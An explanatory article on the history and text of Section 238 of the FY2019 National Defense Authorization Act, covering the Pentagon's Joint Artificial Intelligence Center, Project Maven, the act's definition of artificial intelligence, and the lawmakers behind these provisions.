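# Section 238 of the FY2019 Defense Authorization Act and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

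## The Pentagon's AI work in 2018 and the creation of the center

Section 238 is a provision of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. It directed the US Department of Defense to make one senior official responsible for coordinating its work on artificial intelligence, write a strategic plan, study the technology and define the term "artificial intelligence".

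The Pentagon's founding memo for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake"), its central AI office from 2018 to 2022, is dated 27 June 2018, almost seven weeks before the FY2019 act became law. People mostly remember Section 238 as the law that created the center, but that account can't be right as it stands. Even the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says the department established the center "pursuant to" the act, though its next sentence gives the memo's June date.

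### How a defense authorization act becomes law

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for every fiscal year since 1962. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a bill, which their own chamber amends and votes on. Members of the two chambers then agree on a single text in conference, each chamber votes on it, and the president signs it.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* lists the votes on the bill. The House passed its version by 351 to 66 on 24 May 2018. The Senate replaced the House's text with an amended version of its own committee's bill and passed it by 85 to 10 on 18 June. The conferees reported a compromise between the two texts on 23 July, revised it, partly for technical reasons, and reported it again on 25 July. The House approved it the next day by 359 to 54, and the Senate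 on 1 August by 87 to 10. It was the first NDAA since the one for FY1997 to become law before its fiscal year began.

An NDAA authorizes spending but doesn't provide the money. Legal authority to spend comes from separate appropriations acts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes an authorization act as "basically a directive to Congress itself", which Congress can depart from by appropriating more or less. But when a policy provision in an NDAA orders the secretary of defense to appoint someone or write a plan, the order is law whether or not any money comes with it. The committees also put instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions aren't legally binding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that officials generally treat them as mandates.

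### Some 600 projects, and the one everyone argued about

By the spring of 2018 the Pentagon had many AI projects but a poor overview of them. Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering (in effect the department's chief technology officer), said 592 projects had some form of AI in them, Military Times reported. A defense contractor told MeriTalk, a trade publication, that the department had believed it was funding 38 AI programs until an audit by the contractor's company found 593. The two totals are so close that they probably come from the same audit. The figure of 38 is less certain, because the contractor had an interest in making the audit look worthwhile. "Some form of AI" is also a loose criterion, and Griffin testified in April that not all of these projects belonged in a central hub.

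In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research (quoted in GovAI's *JAIC*). *Deasy directed to establish Pentagon's Joint AI Center* (Doubleday 2018) dates the board's proposal for an "AI center of excellence" to 2017, so the board may have proposed the idea to the leadership more than once. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis confirmed on 12 April 2018 that a center was coming. The next day Griffin said that it would include parts of the intelligence community as well as the armed services.

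AI was then Griffin's responsibility. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, the department's second-ranking official, meant to move it to Dana Deasy, who was about to become chief information officer (CIO), according to Defense Daily's *Defense Department Plans Dedicated AI Development Center Within Six Months*. Shanahan had uses beyond weapons in mind, and described AI as the key to saving billions of dollars on the Pentagon's business and computing systems.

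The best-known AI effort was Project Maven. The deputy secretary of defense set it up in April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), writing that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to move much faster to keep its advantage over its adversaries. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, called it the department's pathfinder for using AI on what intelligence platforms and sensors collect (Shanahan, 2019). In practice, this was mostly drone video. The software identifies and labels objects in the footage and flags the parts that a human analyst should look at. Theodore Johnson, a retired Navy commander, explained in *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018) that there are "not enough eyes to look at every minute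 of video".

Maven's budget also shows how widely authorized and appropriated amounts can differ. According to Cassano, the FY2018 NDAA allotted the project $16 million and the FY2019 act $93.1 million, almost six times as much. But Doubleday (2018) reported in *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'* that appropriators had already given Maven $131 million for FY2018, against a request of $31 million. The figures may not cover the same budget lines. If they do, the "huge boost" in the FY2019 act was less than Maven had received for FY2018.

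Google was one of the companies working on Maven. Its first contract was worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $15 million and eventually $250 million. More than 3,000 employees signed an open letter against building "warfare technology", and some resigned. Many of those who left argued that people, not computers, should categorize drone images, because the military could use the results to decide on lethal strikes. Others objected to any work for the Defense Department. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract.

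Bob Work, the former deputy secretary who founded Maven, replied that the software could save lives by helping to kill terrorists before they attacked or by preventing strikes that would have hit bystanders. He also pointed out that Google was working with parts of the Chinese government on AI. Like the protesters, Work expected Maven's output to influence strikes. They disagreed about whether it would make those strikes better and whether Google should have any part in them.

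### The memo of 27 June 2018

Shanahan signed the memo establishing the JAIC while this dispute was still fresh. Inside Government Contracts (2018), a law firm's blog, quotes its aims: delivering AI-enabled capabilities faster, scaling their impact across the department, and synchronizing the AI work under way. Shanahan gave the center four jobs:

- run "National Mission Initiatives", large projects that apply AI to "a cluster of closely related, urgent, joint challenges" (joint meaning shared by more than one service);
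- build a common foundation of tools, shared data, reusable technology and expertise for the whole department;
- work with industry, universities, allies and other parts of government;
- help the Office of the Secretary of Defense develop a governance framework and standards for AI.

Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization, thought the Pentagon badly needed the second job done. He told Breaking Defense (*Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, 2018) that the military collects huge amounts of surveillance data, doesn't always keep it, and often stores it in formats that machine learning can't easily use.

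The center's director would report to Deasy, who had come from JPMorgan Chase weeks before and was also taking charge of the department's big cloud-computing contract. This made some sense because the center's shared tools and data were supposed to run on the cloud. Griffin was a far more prominent advocate of military AI than Deasy and would go on promoting new AI technology, but he had no clearly specified role in the center. Lewis thought the Pentagon would have to work this out over time. By December, Deasy was saying that Griffin's side did the long-term research while the JAIC put existing technology into use.

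The services and other parts of the department had to coordinate with the center on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year. They kept full control of smaller projects, and the department would review the threshold annually. Breaking Defense took this to mean oversight of "almost all" military AI efforts, which seems too strong. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the JAIC would not control how the services ran these projects or spent their money. The center would start getting them to use common tools, manage data well and test rigorously. It's also unclear how many of the 600 or so projects exceeded the threshold. Google's first Maven contract alone would not have exceeded it.

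Deasy had 30 days to submit a list of initial National Mission Initiatives "to be launched within the next 90 days", along with plans for money and staff. Breaking Defense put the launch deadline at 27 September, three days before the end of the fiscal year. Maven was to be on the list and to move to the JAIC, which Military Times suggested might be a way to keep the project going without Google. When Deasy testified on 11 December, more than two months after the launch deadline, the center was "up and running", but he still spoke of Maven's inclusion in the future tense. The other early initiatives were predictive maintenance (beginning with H-60 helicopters), disaster relief and network defense.

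Shanahan wrote in the memo's first paragraph that the department must pursue AI with "boldness and alacrity" while ensuring a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". The Defense Innovation Board took on the task of helping to turn this commitment into principles and met about it on 11 July. Inside Government Contracts connects that work directly to the trouble with Google. Shanahan took a different tone with the department's own employees. *DoD Setting Up Joint Center to Advance Artificial Intelligence* (Selinger, 2018) quotes him telling them that plenty of people talk about the threat from AI, and "we want to be the threat".

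### The first budget

The often-quoted price of about $1.7 billion comes from a budget request that followed the memo, the Department of Defense's *June 2018 Prior Approval Request (Omnibus)* (2018). Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's comptroller submitted it to Congress on 11 July, despite the June date in its title. It was a reprogramming request, meaning that the department sought to move money Congress had already appropriated for other purposes. The JAIC's share was $70 million for research and development and $5 million for staff.

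The department planned to spend the $70 million on predictive maintenance and a demonstration of "strategic reasoning" in wargames, using the same fast approach as Maven. It estimated the total cost at $1,745.6 million over six fiscal years: $70.0 million in 2018, $89.1 million in 2019, $414.1 million in each of the next three years and $344.2 million in 2023. The request covered only the 2018 money. The 2019 money would need further reprogramming, and funding for later years would have to go through future budgets. Work, who welcomed the center and wished it had come sooner, called its initial funding "quite modest".

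The request also labels the JAIC a "new start". Cassano explains that the Pentagon uses this term for a program that Congress has not authorized in earlier legislation, and that such a request needs committee approval but no vote of the full Congress. The watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense complains that this "short circuits" congressional oversight. The criticism has some force, because the department was requesting a small sum to start the JAIC, which it expected to cost more than twenty times as much.

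### Which came first

The main events of 2018 fall in this order:

- **5 June:** The Senate Armed Services Committee reports its version of the NDAA.
- **June:** Shanahan approves a classified AI strategy and the department sends it to Congress. (A public summary followed in 2019.)
- **27 June:** Shanahan signs the memo establishing the JAIC.
- **23 July:** House and Senate conferees file their first conference report.
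- **13 August:** Trump signs the act, including Section 238.

The center is therefore 47 days older than the law, so Section 238 can't have created it. The Senate bill doesn't seem to have prompted the plan either. The committee reported that bill three weeks before the memo, and officials and congressional staff may well have discussed it, but Mattis had confirmed the plan for a center on 12 April, before either committee had reported a bill, and the Defense Innovation Board's proposal was older still. The "new start" label also suggests that the plan didn't come from Congress, since in July the department was still treating the JAIC as something Congress had yet to authorize.

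Deasy's testimony, four months after the signing, is also consistent with this account. He said that the founding of the JAIC "dovetailed" with Section 238, which aptly describes two efforts that began separately but fit together. He cited the memo and his own authority as CIO, not the new law, as the basis for the power to coordinate projects above $15 million. The claim that the JAIC was created "pursuant to" Section 238 may come partly from a December 2021 memo, in which the Pentagon did cite the section, by then amended, when it set up the JAIC's successor.

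## What Section 238 requires and how its text was written

In Section 238, Congress ordered the Pentagon to coordinate its AI work and to make one senior official, chosen by the secretary of defense, responsible for doing so. It didn't order a new office, and the name "Joint Artificial Intelligence Center" doesn't appear in the section. The word "joint" does appear in its title, "Joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities", which may be one source of the mix-up.

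Justia's *Research and development projects* (2018), an online copy of part of the US Code, shows Section 238 as a note below an older section on defense research, without a code number of its own. The note has seven subsections, (a) to (g).

### Clause by clause

Subsection (a) requires the secretary to establish "a set of activities" to coordinate the department's efforts to develop AI, mature it and move it into operational use. These activities must apply AI to operational problems. The JAIC would fit this description, but so would a committee or a small staff.

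Subsection (b) gave the secretary one year, until 13 August 2019, to designate the senior official. Subsection (c) lists the official's duties, starting with a "detailed strategic plan". The plan must include a roadmap for developing and fielding AI. It must also provide for continuously evaluating AI developed inside and outside the department, and adapting it for military missions and business operations. Congress set no deadline for the plan and didn't require the department to submit it to Congress.

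Next come nine duties under the heading "Acceleration of development and fielding of artificial intelligence". "To the degree practicable", the official must:

- use whatever flexibility exists in the department's rules on personnel, acquisition and partnerships to field AI faster;
- engage with companies, research universities and nonprofit research institutions;
- give the services technical advice and support;
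- support requirements for AI that address the department's most serious capability gaps and are technically feasible;
- develop ways to analyze threats based on AI;
- make sure that laboratories, test ranges and the department's own industrial facilities have the people and equipment they need;
- write guidance on which AI activities to classify;
- work with other officials on "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for developing and using AI in operations;
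- make sure that the services' AI programs match the department's priorities, and coordinate with other agencies, industry and international efforts, including standards bodies.

Section 238 addresses ethics only in the duty on ethical and legal policy. That duty requires the official only to help develop the policies, and it sets no limits on what the military may do with AI. The word "safety" appears in the JAIC memo but not in the section.

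The official's last duty, on governance, is to regularly convene "appropriate officials across the Department." Subsection (d) requires the secretary to give the official access to information about the services' programs, but only as much as the secretary considers appropriate.

Subsection (e) requires the official to study advances in AI and the department's competitiveness in the field, and to report to the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations within one year of the act. The report must recommend how to organize the department for AI, recruit and keep talented people, set common data standards, encourage the sharing of training data, and work with other agencies. It must also include proposals for legislation.

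The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, thought the section "aligns nicely" with the new JAIC but has a broader research mandate, partly because it calls for a review of the department's earlier initiatives. That reading is slightly generous, because the study has to cover past advances in AI as a discipline, which isn't quite the same as auditing past Pentagon projects. But the mandate is broader than the JAIC's in other ways, since it includes laboratories, classification rules and the analysis of other countries' AI.

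Subsection (f) gave the secretary one year to define AI for use within the department, and subsection (g) defines it for Section 238 itself.

Section 238 provides no money for this work, while Section 230 of the same act allows up to $75 million for cooperation with hardware companies and universities. Section 238 also gives the official no control over the services' budgets and no power to give them orders, so the duty to "ensure" that their programs match the department's priorities is hard to carry out without the secretary's backing.

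### What the Senate and the House each contributed

Congress's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* traces Section 238 to two Senate provisions, sections 226 and 5201, and says the House bill "contained no similar provision". The House accepted the Senate text with an amendment that added guidance on governance and a definition, and changed the reporting requirements and timelines.

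This is accurate about the frame. The section 226 in the U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the version the Senate passed on 18 June, has the same title as Section 238 and much of the same text. But most of what the conferees added was House language. It had already appeared in May, in the House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018), the subcommittee's draft of its part of the bill. Comparing the texts gives this picture:

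| Part of Section 238 | Closest earlier text | What the conferees changed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Coordinated activities | Senate 226 | Nothing of substance |
| (b) Designated official | Senate 226 | 180 days became one year |
| (c)(1) Strategic plan | Senate 226 | Added "business operations" |
| (c)(2) Nine duties | Senate 226 | Added acquisition and partnerships to the first duty |
| (c)(3) Governance | House 921 | Dropped the council, kept its purposes |
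| (d) Access to information | Senate 226 | Nothing of substance |
| (e) Study | Senate 226 and House subcommittee 1051 | Merged the two, with a trace of Senate 5201 |
| (f) Department-wide definition | None in these texts | New |
| (g) Definition for the section | House subcommittee 1051 | Almost nothing |

The Senate's section 226 contains the ethics duty in the same words. The Senate passed that section nine days before Shanahan signed the JAIC memo, so the duty can't have been a response to the memo's language on ethics.

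House section 921 would have created an Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Policy and Oversight Council. Knapp, in *A new council could advance artificial intelligence for the military*, called it "much anticipated" when the House committee released an early draft of the bill on 25 April 2018. The research chief would have led the council, and its members would have included the under secretaries for acquisition, personnel and intelligence, the comptroller, the general counsel, the head of each service, the commander of Special Operations Command and the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

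The council had three purposes, and all three survive in the governance clause of the law, almost word for word:

- to "integrate the functional activities" of the department's organizations with respect to AI and machine learning;
- to ensure "efficient and effective" AI capabilities throughout the department;
- to "develop and continuously improve research, innovation, policy, joint processes, and procedures" for AI.

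The only substantive addition is the word "oversight", in the list of things that the improved procedures should facilitate. The conferees dropped the council, saying that the act already had provisions on AI progress and governance elsewhere. The House version had given the council a named chair, a list of members and an order to "operate continuously". Under the law, the official decides whom to convene and how often.

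The study requirement is more of a mix of Senate and House proposals. The Senate wanted a study of the future of AI in the context of the department's missions. The House subcommittee wanted the secretary to carry out a review through the Defense Innovation Board and the research chief, with an initial report after 180 days and a full one after a year. The conferees kept the Senate's single report and added most of the House's topics, including competitiveness, talent, data standards and recommendations for legislation. They dropped the board's role, though the official may have to consult an advisory committee if the secretary thinks it appropriate.

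Section 238 keeps little of the Senate's section 5201. The conferees describe the Senate section as including research on human-machine teaming, which means people and AI systems working together on a task. In Section 238, teaming appears only in part of one recommendation in the study, on data standards and shared training data. These should include data relevant to research on systems that combine AI "with human teams". Section 227 of the act addresses teaming more directly, ordering separate work on ways to "team warfighters with machines".

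The new timeline also allowed the secretary to name the official as late as the day the official's study was due. The Senate's version would have required the secretary to name the official by 9 February 2019, leaving about six months for the study. The conferees extended the deadline for naming the official to a year but left the study's deadline unchanged.

### Who would be in charge

The conferees' joint statement describes the two Senate provisions as requiring the under secretary for research and engineering to "focus and coordinate" the department's AI efforts. But the Senate's section 226 and the enacted law mention only "a senior official".

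The Senate's drafters named the research chief elsewhere in their bill. Section 222, on quantum technology, requires the secretary to act through that official, and section 223, on directed-energy weapons such as lasers, gives the research chief authority over testing. Section 223 also refers to a provision of the FY2017 NDAA under which the research chief was already the official "with principal responsibility for the development and demonstration" of such weapons. Section 238 describes the AI official in nearly the same words. The drafters probably modeled it on the directed-energy provision and expected the research chief to get the AI job, but the text doesn't say so.

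Section 901 of the Senate bill would also have given the research chief authority to direct the services on four "priority emerging technologies". These were probably hypersonics, AI, quantum science and directed energy, which section 231 of the same bill lists as examples of emerging technologies. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Congress created the research chief's post in the FY2017 NDAA to invigorate the department's research and help new technology get into weapons programs. Griffin had held it only since February 2018. The conferees rejected section 901, noting that the secretary could already delegate authority within the department.

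Section 901 would have let a research chief who was also the designated official both coordinate the services' AI work and give the services orders about it. Without that section, the law provides only for coordination. The power to direct the work would have to come from the secretary, who could give it to anyone or keep it.

By the time the conferees reported their text, the JAIC memo had put the new center under Deasy, the CIO. Naming the research chief in the law would have divided responsibility for AI between two senior officials who already had overlapping interests in it. The Senate had used the phrase "a senior official" before the memo existed, so the wording doesn't show that the conferees left the post open to avoid this split. The secretary was free to choose Griffin, Deasy, the JAIC's director or someone else.

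The role is also legally separate from the center. A later NDAA provision, reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, replaces "Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center" in another statute with the official designated under Section 238(b).

### The definition of artificial intelligence

Under subsection (g), "artificial intelligence" includes:

1. a system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and gets better as it is given data;
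2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, for tasks requiring "human-like" abilities, such as perceiving, thinking, planning, learning, communicating or acting physically;
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", including cognitive architectures (computer models of how the mind is organized) and neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
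5. a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, making decisions and acting.

A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions. And because the list begins with "includes", a system that fits none of them might still count.

The conferees took this from section 1051(d) of a draft by the House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The only differences are that "includes each of the following" became "includes the following" and "decisionmaking" became two words.

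The subcommittee's wording in turn closely resembles that of the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, a bipartisan bill from December 2017 that never became law. That bill's definition also had five parts and many of the same phrases, but it treated thinking like a human and acting like a human separately. Its example of acting like a human was passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The bill also had a sliding scale, under which a system could be said to use more AI the more human-like it was at its tasks, and it defined general and narrow AI separately. The subcommittee left out all of this, so under its definition a system either counts as AI or doesn't.

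A program that finds the quickest road route for a supply convoy illustrates how wide the definition is. An officer enters the start, the destination and any closed roads. The program, which does not learn from data, compares routes on a stored map and displays the fastest for the officer to approve or reject.

The program probably isn't AI under the first description, because the officer checks its work, though it probably would be if it rerouted trucks by itself whenever a bridge went down. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the task "requires" human-like planning. A person would have to plan, but the program just does arithmetic. The third doesn't apply. It's doubtful that the program meets the fifth, since it plans toward a goal but doesn't perceive or learn, and it's unclear whether a system needs all seven listed abilities. But the program seems to be AI under the fourth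 description, because choosing a route is a cognitive task and the program approximates it. There is precedent for this, since researchers developed A*, a standard route-finding method, in the 1960s while working on a mobile robot, and AI textbooks still teach it. But many other ordinary programs would qualify by the same reasoning.

In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a 2026 analysis of the definition, Dalton gives arguments for and against this breadth. In its favor, the definition covers older rule-based AI, machine learning and robotics, and it should continue to cover new methods as they appear. The designated official can oversee all of these without arguments over categories, and the department can ask for money for all of them as AI.

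The last advantage is also one of Dalton's main worries. If basic statistical models and rule-based software can count as AI, offices and contractors can relabel conventional systems to attract funds or prestige, a practice known as "AI washing". Dalton also complains that the definition has no thresholds, for example for how much human oversight is "significant" or how well a system must approximate a cognitive task. These criticisms seem right to me for program managers, but they matter less for the definition's purpose in 2018.

 

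An official who coordinates programs can look at too many of them with little harm, but a rule that burdens every AI system needs to define more clearly what counts as AI.

The JAIC is older than the law, so Dalton is wrong to credit the definition with leading to it. The definition's wording came through a House subcommittee and closely follows a civilian bill, so Dalton is also wrong to take its five-part structure as a sign that the Defense Department "grappled seriously" with the breadth of AI.

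Soon after the act passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) objected instead that the description of rational systems implied "a level of autonomy and cognition normally associated with general AI", meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. But the definition sets no minimum level for any of the listed abilities, so a fairly simple robot could qualify.

### Later uses of the definition

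The definition in subsection (g) applies only to Section 238, but other parts of the government soon adopted it. Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on civilian agencies' use of AI, incorporated it by reference. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, did the same in its March 2024 memo on AI. The memo's notes on the definition exclude systems whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote, but they don't exclude any system for being too simple. The convoy program would therefore not count as AI, but a similar program that had learned travel times from data would. The office kept the definition when it replaced the memo in April 2025.

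Congress later adopted a competing definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of the FY2021 NDAA. It defines AI as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the rest of the definition, under which these systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. This definition is more unified than the list in Section 238, but not obviously narrower. The convoy program recommends a route for a person's objective, so any argument over whether it counts as AI would be about whether reading a stored map is perceiving.

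The two definitions now coexist. A Senate bill in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) combined them by giving AI the meaning in the 2020 act and also including everything in the five paragraphs of Section 238(g). Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) noted that there are many definitions of AI and quoted the one in the 2020 act, even though its readers work in the department for which Congress wrote Section 238.

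## The legislators behind the section and what they said

Section 238 has no single author on record. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which supplied its frame, writes most of its bill behind closed doors, and the conferees who added House language in July 2018 named no sponsors for either chamber's text. The public record mainly shows who held the posts responsible for AI and, in a few cases, who offered a particular piece of text. (A "ranking member" is the minority party's most senior member on a committee. In 2018 the Democrats were the minority in both chambers.)

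| Member | Post in 2018 | Documented link to the AI provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Chair, Senate emerging threats subcommittee | Post only |
| Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) | Ranking member, same subcommittee | Post only |
| John McCain (R-Arizona) | Chair, Senate Armed Services Committee | Post only |
| James Inhofe (R-Oklahoma) | Led the Senate committee in McCain's absence | Post only |
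| Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) | Ranking member, Senate Armed Services Committee | Post only |
| Elise Stefanik (R-New York) | Chair, House emerging threats subcommittee | Offered the commission amendment; led the subcommittee whose draft supplied the definition and much of the study |
| James Langevin (D-Rhode Island) | Ranking member, same subcommittee | Cosponsored the commission bill |
| Mac Thornberry (R-Texas) | Chair, House Armed Services Committee | Post only |
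| Adam Smith (D-Washington) | Ranking member, House Armed Services Committee | Post only |
| Grace Meng (D-New York) | None on Armed Services | Offered an amendment on oversight |

Ernst and Heinrich are the senators most likely to have shaped section 226 of the Senate bill, the main source of Section 238, because their subcommittee handled AI. But staff do much of the drafting, and a chair can be responsible for a provision that somebody else proposed. Section 5201, the Senate's other contribution, is even harder to attribute. The committee put its research provisions in the 200s, so an unidentified senator may have added section 5201 after the committee had finished.

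Thornberry described naming the act after McCain as a tribute to his lifetime of service. The name doesn't show that McCain had a special part in the AI provisions. He was at home in Arizona with cancer while Congress worked on the bill. When the House debated the final text on 26 July 2018, Thornberry said that McCain "helped guide" it from there, with Inhofe acting on his behalf (Congressional Record, *Conference Report on H.R. 5515, National Defense Authorization Act*, 2018).

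Meng is probably the source of the word "oversight" in Section 238's governance clause, which the conferees adapted from the House's proposed AI council. On 23 May 2018 the House adopted a package of 18 amendments, including one by Meng that, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018), made oversight one of the council's responsibilities.

### Stefanik's commission and the Pentagon's own review

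Stefanik has the best-documented influence on Section 238, but she promoted a different project under her own name. In March 2018 she introduced a bill to create an independent National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI’s national security benefits* reported that the commission would advise the president and Congress on subjects such as data standards, research partnerships and recruitment. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists eight cosponsors, including Langevin and two other Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) reported that Stefanik already planned to attach the bill to the FY2019 NDAA.

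A month later Stefanik's subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon conduct its own review. Committee staff told Defense Daily that the department had "some 500-plus" AI projects and activities without necessarily having a policy for where they were headed. The subcommittee approved its draft unanimously on 26 April. Stefanik said at the meeting that the draft "better organizes" the department to "oversee, accelerate and integrate" AI.

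The two proposals share some of their wording. The subcommittee's draft, quoted in FedScoop's *Pentagon development of AI, quantum tech urged in defense bill*, told the secretary of defense to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of" AI. Stefanik's amendment creating the commission, printed in the Congressional Record (2018), gives the commission that instruction in the same words. The amendment also contains the definition of AI that the conferees put into Section 238. The Section 238 study and the commission therefore probably came from the same drafting work, by Stefanik's office, the subcommittee's staff or both.

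Section 1051 was the internal review in the subcommittee's draft, but in the enacted law it creates the commission.

The House adopted Stefanik's amendment on 24 May. The House Armed Services Committee's *FINAL PASSAGE* (2018) lists it in a package of 23, alongside measures on jobs for military spouses and names on the Vietnam Veterans Memorial. Members approved the package by voice vote, which doesn't record individual votes. *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (Thomas, 2018) calls Stefanik "the key lawmaker" behind the commission, and Trump signed the act at Fort Drum, in her district. That credit is well founded but doesn't extend to all of Section 238.

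Under the amendment, the secretary of defense would choose two of the commission's 15 members and the secretary of commerce one. The Republican and Democratic leaders of six congressional committees would choose the other 12. The commission could spend up to $10 million and would close in October 2020, though Congress later gave it more time.

The commission had a broader task than the Pentagon's study. It had to consider how the United States as a whole could keep a technological advantage, and the risks of military AI at home and abroad. The amendment required the commission to cover subjects that included the law of armed conflict, ethics and "escalation dynamics" (how AI might make a crisis or war grow).

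Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, led the commission with Bob Work, the founder of Project Maven. Its final report, published in March 2021, urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the necessary training, data and computing in place across the force. It also urged the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

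Langevin and Stefanik then worked to turn the recommendations into law. In 2021 the House committee adopted 11 of their amendments to the next NDAA by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. One would create a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon. Another would put ethical use and responsible development "front and center" in the department's science and technology strategy.

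### The dangers they named

The danger these members talked about most was that China or Russia would overtake the United States. Ernst made this case at a hearing of her subcommittee on 12 March 2019. The Office of Senator Joni Ernst's *Chairman Ernst Holds ETC Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* gives her opening remarks, in which she cited China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in the field "will rule the world". Both countries, she said, were investing heavily in AI to gain an advantage in war. (Ernst dated the Chinese plan to the previous year, but it came out in 2017.)

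Stefanik used similar arguments throughout the period, though she usually included the economy. When she introduced her bill in March 2018, she said that becoming "the global leader" in AI was critical to both the national security and the economy of the United States. In the House debate that July, she called AI a "decisive technology". Three years later, in her statement on the 11 amendments, she warned that adversaries were taking "substantial steps to surpass us". In his statement on the same occasion, Langevin said he expected wars to depend less on any one weapon than on connecting systems and analyzing data from hundreds of sensors, and concluded that "we must innovate faster".

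Pentagon officials encouraged this view. Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, told Stefanik's subcommittee on 11 December 2018 that the country was "in danger of losing" its leadership in AI to China, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Senate committee had made a broader version of the argument in its July 2018 summary of the act, warning that America no longer had the military edge it once had. But while the committee listed additions of $150 million for hypersonics, $40 million for directed energy and $10 million for quantum science in that summary, it promised coordinated research on AI without giving an amount.

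Of the legislators' worries, Section 238 most directly addresses disorganization. Ernst spoke of "hundreds of disparate AI efforts" across many offices and asked her witnesses how coordination could help the department adopt AI faster. She and the House committee's staff saw the scattered projects mainly as an obstacle to keeping up with rivals. Ernst didn't suggest that a lack of supervision might make them unsafe.

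These members said much less about unlawful or unethical use, even though the texts they passed address it. Section 238 includes a duty on ethical and legal policy, and Stefanik's amendment includes clauses on ethics and the law of armed conflict. Members said more about China, but CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) finds only an indirect reference to international competition in Section 238, in its provisions on recruiting talent and using commercial research. Members may have seen competition as the reason to act and ethics as something for experts to work out. In the July 2018 debate, Smith said he wanted a better picture of how many civilian casualties American operations caused and how to reduce them, but he didn't connect the subject to AI.

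None of these members discussed unreliable or insecure AI systems in the statements above. Stefanik devoted much of her July speech to cyberattacks, but she meant attacks on infrastructure and defense contractors, not attempts to deceive or corrupt an AI model. Nor did any of the members warn in these statements, between 2018 and 2021, that people might lose control of AI. The nearest thing to such a warning is the commission's duty to study escalation, which could include machines reacting to each other faster than commanders can intervene.

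AI wasn't a major topic when the House approved the final bill. Thornberry, Smith and Langevin didn't mention it in their opening speeches on 26 July, though Langevin praised the bill's support for railguns, directed energy and unmanned vehicles. The following year, after Smith had become chair, his committee considered FY2020 bill amendments on AI strategy and recruitment for the JAIC with "minimal debate or discussion", MeriTalk reported.

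### Speed and restraint

The case for speed is that AI will help decide who wins wars, so if rivals are investing heavily and the Pentagon is slow to turn research into equipment, Congress should help it move faster. Thornberry had long argued that Congress should do this for military technology in general. At a House Armed Services Committee (2018) hearing on 17 April, he said that reforming how the Pentagon buys things should save money but, "even more importantly", make the department more agile.

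None of the nine Armed Services leaders said in these statements that the Pentagon should field AI more slowly. The strongest objections in 2018 came from outside Congress, from Google employees who protested against Project Maven. Neither Stefanik nor Langevin mentioned the protest in the House debate that July.

In April 2023, Mike Rounds, the ranking Republican on the Senate committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked three witnesses about pausing development of the most advanced AI, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for in an open letter. All three said a pause would be neither practicable nor militarily advisable, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*. Later that year, Rounds, Heinrich and two other senators hosted a forum on AI and national security. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements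 From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists "maximizing AI development" to strengthen the military among the forum's themes.

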